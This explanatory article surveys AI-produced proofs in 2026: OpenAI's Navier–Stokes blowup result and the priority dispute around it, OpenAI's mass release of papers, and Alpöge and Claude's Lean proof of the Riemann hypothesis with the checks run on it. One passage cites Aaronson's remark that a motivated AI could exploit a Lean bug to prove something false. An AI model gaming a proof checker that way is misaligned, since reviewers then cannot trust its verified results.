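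The difficulty comes from the term (u·∇)u. A moving fluid carries its own velocity along with it, so a fast flow can make itself faster, while viscosity smooths out differences in velocity. A much simpler equation, y′ = y² − y, has similar opposing effects, with y² driving growth and −y acting as friction. If y starts at 1/2, it decays to zero, but if it starts at 2, it becomes infinite after about 0.69 units of time, which mathematicians call a blowup or a singularity. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow can also grow without bound in a finite time.

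Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations exist in a generalized sense, but nobody could show whether they stay smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. Charles Fefferman's official statement of the problem lists four theorems, and proving any one of them would settle the question. In versions A and B, smooth flows stay smooth when no external force acts, either in unlimited space or in space that repeats periodically. In versions C and D, a flow can blow up in those two settings, possibly under a smooth external force.

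OpenAI's system proved C and D. In its solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. The fluid's total energy stays bounded, but its speed becomes infinite near a single point.

### Ten thousand agents

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They ran the new model on all the open ones and a few other important problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they worked in groups whose members could message each other.

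OpenAI's staff steered the search in several ways:

- They gave different groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove A or B and others C or D.
- They added easier problems. One asked whether the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can blow up without an external force. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that they can.
- After seeing the Euler proof, they moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the proof in the agents' prompts.
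- They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.
- They switched the agents to a further trained version of the model partway through.

The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to formalize and check it in Lean. The Lean version has about 230,000 lines, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

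The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion across all the problems. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives also put the cost in the millions.

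So the agents produced the proof, but people chose the problem, divided it into versions, noticed which easier result mattered and redirected the effort. OpenAI does not mention its staff giving the agents any mathematical hints.

### A vortex and its pulses

Any flow satisfies the equations if f is defined as the force they require, so it is easy to write down a solution that blows up. But this force normally becomes infinite too. The proof therefore has to find a flow whose fastest-growing terms cancel, so that the force stays smooth. OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* builds one from three parts.

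The first is the core, a spinning column of fluid. Fluid spirals in toward the axis and escapes upward and downward. Moving inward speeds up the spin, as it does for a skater who pulls in her arms. When time τ remains before the blowup, the core's radius is about τ^(1/2), its height τ^(1/2−h) and its speed τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a fixed number below 0.01. If h is 0.005 and only a millionth of the original time remains, the radius has shrunk by a factor of 1,000 and the speed has grown by a factor of about 1,070. The energy in the core has still fallen by a factor of about 800, because the volume has shrunk by a factor of almost a billion.

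The second part is a calm exterior, where the fluid circles the axis more slowly farther out. The core and the exterior each nearly satisfy the equations, but the ring between them does not. Without modification, the ring would need an infinite force.

The third part fills this gap with small waves, or pulses, in the ring. A pulse's velocity averages to zero around the circle, but the momentum it carries does not. Suppose the fluid spins one unit faster than its surroundings where the wave moves outward at one unit of speed, and one unit slower where the wave moves inward at the same speed. The products are (+1)(+1) and (−1)(−1), both +1, so the wave carries spin outward everywhere. The proof uses two families of pulses that carry spin and vertical momentum in different proportions, mixed so that they supply exactly the missing momentum.

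An extremely weak external force starts each pulse. The vortex then amplifies the pulse, which draws energy from the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of fluid. The same motion keeps shortening the pulse's wavelength until viscosity damps it out. New pulses follow at ever smaller scales until the blowup. A long series of corrections removes the remaining errors.

OpenAI's paper cites earlier work behind most of these ingredients. Physicists had criteria for when a rotating flow amplifies waves, and exact formulas for waves in a shearing fluid. Sara Daneri and László Székelyhidi had used oscillations to produce a prescribed stress in the Euler equations. The earlier work lacked a vortex and a set of pulses that fit together well enough to leave a smooth force. The result is an example of the third step on the scale from retrieval to new concepts, joining techniques from distant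 fields, although the physics of unstable vortices and the mathematics of the Euler equations are not very distant.

Two specialists, Lei and Ren (2026), have since reworked the proof in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*. They reuse two ideas that they credit to OpenAI. The first is a way of cancelling five accumulated errors so that a change to the vortex in one place does not spread to the rest. The second is a set of conditions under which the two families of pulses can always supply the missing stress. Lei and Ren drop several stages of the original vortex and replace an infinite sequence of corrections with a single equation, which they solve all at once on each range of scales. Their version is evidence that mathematicians can understand ideas in the original proof and use them elsewhere.

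*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the Lean proof with the written paper and finds that the Lean files prove a weaker version of one estimate, in Lemma 8.6. This does not put the theorem in doubt, because Lean checks every step leading to the final statement. But a successful Lean check does not guarantee that the written argument, which is the one people learn from, is correct.

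### The earlier work and the dispute over it

Most specialists were trying to make the equations blow up without an external force, but Diego Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa were among the few who concentrated on blowup with one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes their method as an infinite cascade of layers, each of which is a well-behaved solution. Tao (2026) explains that the existing flow exponentially amplifies a small, rapidly varying wave, which takes over just before the blowup and amplifies the next, smaller wave. By 2023 the pair had a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, but the infinite sum of the layers' forces lacked the smoothness that the Clay problem requires.

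Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent about a year trying to make it smooth, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex heavily. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), a related paper on fluids in porous rock and soil, describes how the work on that problem was divided. Claude picked out the key elements of the earlier proof and reproduced the argument. The people supplied ideas for adapting it, and the models tracked the constants, drafted the text and wrote the Lean version.

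On 15 August the pair had a breakthrough, and by 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can blow up with a smooth force. They planned to spend weeks making it readable, but released it just before midnight on 7 September after hearing that news of their work had reached OpenAI. In an accompanying apology, Buckmaster said that one of the papers "can only be described as AI slop". OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about 12 hours after the release.

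In the statement Willison quotes, Buckmaster writes that OpenAI eventually agreed it had sent its first prompt only after information about his work with Alpöge had reached the company. The two had put all their drafts into Codex, and Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. He was told that the model did not look up user data, but he got no answer when he asked again about training. He also found it suspicious that OpenAI had succeeded with an external force, an approach hardly anybody else was taking.

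OpenAI agrees that the rumour started its effort and that it later traced the rumour to Alpöge and Buckmaster. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thinks it unlikely, but "cannot rule out", that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It says it contacted them on 6 September, after completing its own proof, to offer a joint announcement, and it recognises their priority on the Euler equations with a force. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the approaches appear to be different", which Buckmaster disputes, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*.

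In both Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method and OpenAI's proof, a larger flow amplifies smaller waves, but the central mechanism is different, which supports Altman. In the former, as Tao describes it, the small waves barely act back on the larger flow. In OpenAI's proof, the effect of the pulses on the vortex keeps the force smooth. A model can pick up an idea in training and use it in another form, so this difference does not show whether OpenAI's model had learned something useful from the drafts, and only OpenAI could investigate that.

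The rumour also mattered, because hearing that somebody has solved a problem is a reason to spend millions of dollars on it. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour of a flaw is often enough for others to find it. But the choice of an external force need not have come from the rumour, since OpenAI had assigned groups to all four versions of the Clay problem.

The agents could also read published papers, and neither side disputes that the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were public. Quanta concludes that both teams relied heavily on these papers, and Fefferman calls the two men the heroes of the story. OpenAI's paper lists 16 references, none of which is to their work.

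A similar question had come up in August, when OpenAI released solutions by GPT-6 Astra to ten open problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* records that researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas came from their own unpublished work. Comparing dates settled the question for some Erdős problems, but it cannot do so in such cases because a model may have seen a result before anyone published it.

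### Removing the force

Many specialists regard the external force in OpenAI's solution as a loophole. The force is smooth but very contrived, and these specialists wanted to know whether a fluid can break down by its own motion. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett, for *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that "the Clay problem is settled" but that the main problem about the equations is not.

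Nine days after the announcement, *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) showed why the force was essential. The paper considers any flow that shares two features with OpenAI's, the growth rates of its vortex and a core that is perfectly symmetric about the axis. It allows the force to be zero, but assumes that it is bounded, along with its first two derivatives, and analytic, which means that its values in one small region determine its values everywhere.

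The argument has three steps. An analytic force makes the velocity analytic at every moment before the blowup. An analytic flow that is symmetric in the core must then be symmetric everywhere, which rules out the pulses because they vary around the circle. Finally, a symmetric flow with these growth rates stays smooth, so it never blows up. The theorem excludes only flows with both features, so another kind of flow might still blow up without a force.

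On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up from a smooth start with no external force. According to Lei and Ren, the speed in OpenAI's solution grows slightly faster than τ^(−1/2), while in the new solution it grows at that rate. The new flow is also discretely self-similar, meaning that it looks the same when magnified by a certain fixed factor.

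Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that the paper has 79 pages and the Lean version about 600,000 lines. The Lean proof assumes that a particular flow pattern, found numerically, exists. A separate computation with strict bounds on rounding errors supports this assumption, but by 21 November the pair had published neither the pattern nor the computation. Buckmaster called the paper "unpolished and heavily LLM-assisted", and said that after September they couldn't risk waiting. It is hard to judge from outside how much the humans contributed. *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026) reports the pair's own description, that Claude proved the result under their guidance.

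With Matei Coiculescu, they also published a readable proof that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up without an external force, a result OpenAI's agents had shown in September.

### 722 papers in one day

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, from most broad areas of mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that this is 1 to 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000. By that estimate, the Navier–Stokes proof took at least 6,500 times as many tokens as the average result.

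OpenAI also reported that it had posed about 4,000 problems, which makes it possible to calculate a success rate:

| Outcome | Problems | Share of the 372 | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any result in the release | 372 | 100% | 9.3% |
| Full solution | about 234 | 63% | 5.9% |
| Solution of special cases only | about 100 | 27% | 2.5% |
| Complete proof in Lean | about 156 | 42% | 3.9% |
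| Settled by a counterexample | 78 | 21% | 2.0% |

The rows overlap because a full solution may also have a Lean proof. The model fully solved about one in 17 of the problems. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each of the 372 results cost between about $1,100 and $10,800.

The 9.3% rate depends on the choice of problems, so it is not a general measure of ability. Leech and colleagues contrast it with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. They also count as solved 90 of the 500 problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics, or 18%.

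AlphaEvolve could find better examples but could not prove general statements. Here, about four-fifths of the results were not counterexamples, and most of those were general proofs.

By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of its 722 papers and repaired 14 others, a total of 2.4%. Leech and colleagues regard repairs at this rate as normal for research mathematics. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Shurui Liu of Stanford attributes the three withdrawals to a sign error. He also reports a later test of 11 OpenAI papers using OSVerify, a checking system he and his collaborators built, in which one agent proposes errors and another tests whether they are real. OSVerify found mistakes in all 11, which suggests that more than 2.4% of the papers contain mistakes. Mistakes in proofs can often be repaired, though, so the share of papers with mistakes is not the share with false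 theorems.

A Lean proof rules out errors of that sort, but somebody still has to compare each formal statement with the original problem. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had done this for the whole release. The comparison is easy for some results, such as the one about the zeta function, whose formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition already in Mathlib.

OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results, so the public can see little of how the model worked.

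### No zeros beyond 7/8

The zeta function is an infinite sum, 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on, which mathematicians have extended to almost all complex numbers s. Its zeros, the values of s at which it equals 0, control how evenly the primes are spread. The relevant zeros all have a real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that this real part is always exactly 1/2.

Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region along each edge of this strip, and that region narrowed farther up. In a 199-page proof, OpenAI's model showed that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetric about the middle of the strip, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, and the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip's width. It also covers a large family of related functions and rules out Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros that had obstructed number theorists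 for decades.

The result improves the estimate of how many primes lie below a large number x. The true count differs from the standard prediction by at most about x^(7/8), apart from smaller factors. No earlier theorem had proved a bound with a fixed exponent below 1. For x = 10⁴⁰ there are about 10³⁸ primes, and the error is at most about 10³⁵, or a thousandth of the total. The Riemann hypothesis would bring the error down to about 10²⁰.

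Leech and colleagues looked at what is new in the proof. It contains a new sieve, a method for counting primes by removing multiples of smaller numbers and estimating what remains. But the paper presenting the proof describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. By that description, the proof is a recombination, at the third or perhaps the second step of the scale, plus one new tool. Leech and colleagues quote a commentator's verdict of "nothing much" on its originality, but add a question mark.

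The number theorist Frank Calegari, judging the outcome rather than the ingredients, called it "a very strong intermediate result" and added that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis six weeks later.

This result was not produced in three hours. OpenAI says it did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more computing.

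### Hilbert's tenth problem with fractions

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a general method to decide whether an equation such as y² = x³ − 2 has a solution in whole numbers. This one does, since 5² = 3³ − 2. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, completed a proof that no such method exists.

The equation 2x = 1 has a solution in fractions but not in whole numbers, while x² + y² = 3 has no solution in either. A method that decides whether any equation has a solution in fractions might exist, even though no such method exists for whole numbers.

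The obvious way to rule out a method for fractions is to describe the whole numbers in terms of fractions. Suppose an equation with a parameter n had a solution in fractions exactly when n is a whole number. Adding one copy of this equation for each unknown would turn any question about whole numbers into a question about fractions. A method for fractions would then answer every question about whole numbers, which is impossible. But nobody has found such an equation.

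OpenAI's model proved that no method exists for fractions either, in a 62-page paper that avoids describing the whole numbers in this way. The proof depends on two other new papers in the release, one about elliptic curves and one about a conjecture of Jean-Marc Fontaine and Barry Mazur, so an error in either would affect it. Elliptic curves were a natural tool, since Peter Koymans and Carlo Pagano had used them in 2024 to extend the negative answer from the ordinary whole numbers to the whole numbers of every number field. The model had to prove new theorems about elliptic curves before it could use them, so it did more than combine published results.

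### A faster Fourier transform

The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into waves of different frequencies. For n measurements, the direct calculation takes about n² operations. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, splits the measurements into those at even and odd positions, transforms each half, and combines the results with about n further operations. Repeating the split within each half brings the total to about n log n operations.

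Fast methods for multiplying very large whole numbers use the same transform, because it turns one long multiplication into many small ones. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a way to multiply n-digit numbers in about n log n steps. In a 2026 note on OpenAI's algorithm, Harvey writes that mathematicians widely believed this was the best possible speed.

On 6 October OpenAI published algorithms for both tasks that need very slightly fewer than n log n steps, as the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse*. On 24 November, according to Andreas Maier (2026) in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, the company proved that about n times the square root of log n operations are enough for the Fourier transform and that no method can use fewer, and the proof has been checked in Lean. The theorem concerns linear circuits, which can only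 add numbers and multiply them by constants.

For about a million measurements, ignoring constant factors, the three counts are:

| Method | Operations |
|---|---|
| Direct calculation, n² | 1.1 trillion |
| Fast Fourier transform, n log n | 21 million |
| New bound, n√(log n) | 4.7 million |

The new method may not be faster in practice, because its constant factors may be large. Rounding error is another obstacle. Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that a circuit needs about n log n operations if the constants it multiplies by stay below a fixed limit. Any faster circuit must therefore multiply by constants that grow with n, which tends to magnify rounding errors.

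This goes further than the matrix multiplication records, because the new algorithm works for every n and the November theorem also proves that no linear circuit can do better.

### How original specialists found them

Tao, Calegari and Aaronson have all commented on these results, but they focus on different things. Calegari compares the strength of the 7/8 theorem with what number theorists thought possible. Aaronson discusses the importance of the question, and Leech and colleagues quote his blog's description of Hilbert's tenth problem over the fractions as arguably the biggest open problem of its kind.

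Tao pays more attention to where an idea came from and whether people have absorbed it. In a September comment, he called Alpöge and Buckmaster's work on the Euler equations a remarkable achievement and said it pushed forward an approach that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed. He spent most of the comment on how that approach works.

The same proof can rate differently on the three criteria. The 7/8 theorem scores low if one counts new ingredients and very high by Calegari's standard, so recombining known ideas can produce a result that experts had thought out of reach. The Fourier transform is a similar case, since experts had come to expect that n log n was the limit for circuits with unrestricted constants, but nobody had proved it.

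Understanding can also lag far behind proof. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks the three results of 20 November by how well they were understood, with the readable Euler proof first, the Navier–Stokes proof second and the Riemann hypothesis last.

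## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann remarked in passing that the zeros of the zeta function that matter for the primes "very probably" all lie on one line. *The Riemann Hypothesis*, a survey from February 2026, still called this perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. On 20 November that year, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis that he and Claude had found, together with a proof of a more general statement.

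### What the hypothesis says

The zeta function is connected to the primes because, as Leonhard Euler discovered, its sum over all whole numbers equals a product with one factor for each prime:

```
1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …  =  1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …
```

*The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains why the zeta function, a sum over all positive whole numbers, equals a product with one factor for each prime. The factor for 2 accounts for the powers of 2, starting with 1, and the factor for 3 does the same for the powers of 3. Multiplying them gives every number built from 2s and 3s exactly once. At s = 2 the full sum is about 1.645, and the factors for 2, 3 and 5 alone give 1.5625.

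The extended function is 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives an equivalent version of the hypothesis about counting primes. Suppose each whole number x were prime with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others. This model predicts about 78,627 primes up to a million. The true number is 78,498, so the error is 129, which is less than 1,000, the square root of a million. The Riemann hypothesis is that, as the upper limit increases, the error never grows much faster than the limit's square root.

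Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. One of them is 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, where the sign of each term depends on the remainder when its odd number is divided by 4. The zeros of this function control how evenly the odd primes split between remainder 1 and remainder 3. Up to 100, 11 primes have remainder 1 and 13 have remainder 3.

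### Stepanov's repeated roots

Alpöge calls the proof a descendant of an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov was working on a counterpart of the hypothesis in arithmetic modulo a prime p, where only remainders matter. The counterpart concerns the number of solutions of equations such as y² = x³ + 2. For a cubic like this one, that number differs from p by at most 2√p, so the square root has the same role as in counting primes. André Weil had proved the theorem for all curves in the 1940s with a great deal of geometry, whereas Stepanov's proof for many of them needed little more than polynomials.

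When p = 7, the nonzero squares modulo p are 1, 2 and 4, and x³ + 2 is congruent to one of these when x is 0, 3, 5 or 6. Stepanov's method gives an upper bound on the number of such x without testing every value of x.

The proof starts from the fact that a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. A number v is a nonzero square modulo 7 exactly when v³ = 1, so each x being counted is a root of (x³ + 2)³ − 1. This polynomial has degree 9, so it has at most 9 roots, but that bound is useless because there are only seven values of x.

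Stepanov looked for a polynomial that has each of these x as a repeated root. If every one is a root at least m times over, there can be at most d/m of them. Here is one such polynomial, with f standing for x³ + 2 and f′ for its derivative, 3x²:

```
2f·(f³ − 1) − f′·(x⁷ − x)
```

At each x being counted, f³ = 1 and x⁷ = x, so the polynomial is 0. Its derivative is also 0 there, so each such x is at least a double root. The degree is 12, so there are at most 12/2 = 6 such x. In this example the polynomial simplifies to 2x³(x³ + 1)³ modulo 7. All four values of x are triple roots, and 12/3 = 4 is the exact count.

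The same method works for any cubic and any odd prime, and gives an upper bound of (3p + 3)/4. For p = 1,009 that is 757, while the true number is always within 34 of 505. To get a bound close to the true number, Stepanov needed roots that repeat about √p times. The derivative of xᵖ is p·xᵖ⁻¹, which is 0 modulo p, so he could use high powers of x without making the derivatives more complicated.

None of this carries over directly to the ordinary primes. A polynomial's derivatives show how often a root repeats, but the number 12 is not a function of anything, so it has no derivative. In the announcement quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says that multiplicity over the integers would correspond to "something like differentiating whole numbers".

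### Six weeks in the autumn

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes Alpöge as a number theorist and junior fellow at the Harvard Society of Fellows who now works at Anthropic. Alpöge says that as a student he planned to attempt the hypothesis decades later, and tried to learn every tool that might matter.

In August Anthropic had already announced a theorem that came out of Claude's unsuccessful attempt to prove the hypothesis. It raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Alpöge was one of the two company mathematicians who reviewed it. Anthropic said at the time that it didn't expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*.

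The new proof started from OpenAI's work. The papers OpenAI released on 6 October included an argument about Siegel zeros, which attracted little attention because another result in the release was stronger. Alpöge says he recognised the argument at once as Stepanov's method without multiplicity, and he praises OpenAI's taste in including it.

The announcement includes a rough timeline, which Claude compiled:

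| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 October | The "Stepanov determinant" from OpenAI's release. Soon afterwards, a determinant shows that a certain quantity is never negative, which is Stepanov's method with multiplicity one |
| 9 October | On a special kind of elliptic curve, repeated derivatives of a theta function turn out to be divisible by high powers of certain primes |
| 19 October onward | A proof of theorems by Weil and Pierre Deligne that depends only on signs |
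| 20 October | A switch to a particular sum over the prime powers |
| 16 November | The generalized Riemann hypothesis |

The entry for 9 October gives a first substitute for repeated roots. It replaces the vanishing derivative in Stepanov's setting with divisibility of a number by a high power of p.

The sign argument belongs to the simpler setting in which Alpöge began. Weil's and Deligne's theorems show that certain sums M, with q terms of size about 1, come to only about √q because most of the terms cancel. The new argument multiplies k copies of M together. It compares the product with N, a weighted count of the solutions of x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + xₖ₋₁xₖ = 0 modulo q, by means of the equation:

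```
qN = Mᵏ + R
```

Fourier analysis limits the remainder R to about q^((k+3)/2). A fact from geometry gives N the opposite sign to Mᵏ, so the two cannot cancel and Mᵏ cannot be larger than R. Taking the k-th root limits M to about q^(1/2 + 3/(2k)). For q of about a million, where √q is about 1,000, a chain of 3 gives a useless limit of a million, a chain of 30 gives about 2,000, and a chain of 300 gives about 1,070.

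Alpöge writes that he wanted to combine two quite different ideas from the simpler setting, but he does not name them. He calls one "new and shocking" and says it made a celebrated theorem very simple, which fits the sign argument. The other is probably Stepanov's.

### A chain of theta lifts

The next step was to make the same tricks work for the ordinary primes. An automorphic form is a function with a very large group of symmetries. A classic example comes from the theta series 1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + …, whose exponents are the square numbers. Mathematicians also use functions of this kind to turn an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into one for another, which they call a theta lift. Since the output is also an automorphic form, it can be lifted again.

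Alpöge says the turning point was a determinant, built from automorphic forms, that behaved as if it had multiplicity 2. He had been searching for such a determinant by analogy with the simpler setting. More lifts gave more multiplicity, so the question was how many to use. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts. For primes up to a million, that means a thousand lifts, where number theorists would ordinarily use one or a few. Alpöge expected this alone to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Yet he adds that the number could hardly have been anything else, and Stepanov's method, which needs roots that repeat about √p times, does suggest it.

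The sum over primes that the proof controls is:

```
G(y) = Σ Λ(n)·(y/n − 1) − y·log y + (1 + γ)·y
```

The sum runs over n up to y. Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise, and γ is a constant, about 0.577. For y = 10 the formula gives 1.861. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) is always within about 0.046·√y of log 2π, which is about 1.838, so at y = 10 it must be within about 0.146 of that value.

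A zero with real part 0.6 would make G swing up and down by an amount that grows like y^0.6 and eventually breaks out of this band. Because the swings go both ways, it is enough to show that G doesn't rise too high, and a theorem of Edmund Landau makes this precise. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the Lean code, divides the argument into three stages:

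1. The theta lifts, together with other tools from number theory, show that a combination of sums like G stays below x^(1/2 + 9ε). Here ε is as small as one likes, and the bound holds for every x from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y. The sums enter the combination with positive weights, so the swings that a zero causes in different sums cannot cancel.
2. Analysis turns the bound into a statement about zeros. Any zero with real part above 1/2 would eventually violate it.
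3. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so if there are none to the right of it, there are none to the left.

The first stage contains nearly all the difficulty. *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026), a later paper that extends the method, gives a shorter description. One determinant of iterated theta lifts has an upper and a lower bound whose main terms agree, and the remainder is the one-sided estimate for the primes.

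### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge chose the problem. By his account, he noticed the link between OpenAI's argument and Stepanov's, chose the two ideas to combine, and steered the work to a situation that resembled the simpler one. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him. He credits Claude with the length of the chain and says that tens of similar surprises followed. He admits he has little mastery of automorphic forms on the larger groups the proof needs, so Claude was the expert in that part. He and Claude formalized the result together.

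This is a participant's account, written within days of the discovery. Alpöge warns that in the areas where Claude was the expert, he is paraphrasing a machine-written summary that "might make zero sense". The account is probably more reliable about the direction of the work than about who deserves credit for any single step. Still, it gives people a larger role than they had in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, where staff moved agents between problems but, as far as OpenAI has reported, gave no mathematical hints. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), Calegari, who writes the blog Persiflage, asks how much of Alpöge's success with AI reflects skill and how much reflects better models and more computing power, and answers "surely some of both".

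### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof only in Lean. He and Claude had also produced a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, whose Theorem 1 opened with the observation that a real number different from 1/2 must be larger or smaller than 1/2. Alpöge judged the prose version inappropriate to publish.

The Lean library has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, but a reader needs only two short files to see what it proves. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, a visual map of the code, one file states the theorems and the other proves them by citing results from the remaining 175,185.

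Several groups checked the library within a day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT posted his results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the number theorist Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo posted his in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Each check removes a different reason for doubt:

| Check | What it rules out |
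|---|---|
| Two programs compared the final theorem with Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis | A valid proof of the wrong theorem |
| Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof | A result that depends on one person's machine |
| Lean listed the axioms behind the five main theorems and found only its three standard ones | An unproved assumption hidden somewhere in the code |
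| Sutherland compared 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte | An altered definition in the shared library |
| Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof | A bug in any one checker |
| Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with proofs of their own correctness | A flaw in Lean's logic that the proof exploits |
| The final checks ran on a plain export of the proof | Malicious code in the source files |

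*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how the two mathematicians added the zeta function and a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, more than a year before anybody had a proof. Rubinstein and Sutherland both used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run their checks, but the checkers themselves determined whether the proof passed. One of these, nanoda, checked all 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend and found no errors.

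On 21 November the Lean community blog certified the statement and the proof as correct. The day before, Aaronson had noted that a sufficiently motivated AI could probably exploit a bug in Lean to prove something false, though he saw no sign of that here. He added that so far no AI result with a Lean proof had needed retracting, while several without one had.

Alpöge expected the argument to shrink quickly, and it did. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. Rubinstein gives its length as about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original, with a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. By the next day the rewritten proof had passed the same kinds of checks, and six kernels had accepted it. The reduction suggests that most of the original was repetition, but 76,000 lines of Lean are still far from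 an explanation that a person could follow.

### How much of it is established theory

Rubinstein has been writing such an explanation with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. The second version of his working guide, dated 22 November, has 265 pages and covers only the zeta function. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from three ingredients. The main one is an upper bound on a certain sum over the prime powers, and the other two are estimates for Dirichlet characters (the sign patterns behind L-functions). He proves the two estimates from theorems in the literature. He does not prove the upper bound, but reduces it to thirteen hypotheses in classical language and notes what he takes from the Lean code. The guide also works through the simplest case, which involves a figure-eight curve called the lemniscate, and lists the published results that the Lean proof uses.

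This division shows fairly well where the new material is. The step from a one-sided bound to a statement about zeros is textbook analysis. Landau's theorem is more than a century old, and Riemann proved the symmetry of the zeros. The construction behind the main inequality also draws heavily on existing theory, including theta lifts and the Galois representations attached to automorphic forms (which encode the symmetries of an equation's solutions as matrices). It also uses bounds in the style of Iwasawa theory, which studies how arithmetic quantities change up an infinite tower of number fields.

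Some of the necessary theory is recent. Axiom Math's extension relies on three published results without proving them again. Two teams proved one of these, an averaged version of a formula conjectured by Pierre Colmez, in the last decade. The others are theorems by Samit Dasgupta, Mahesh Kakde and colleagues on the Brumer–Stark conjecture, which concerns special numbers in number fields. So a mathematician with the same idea in the 1990s might have lacked some of the tools for such a proof.

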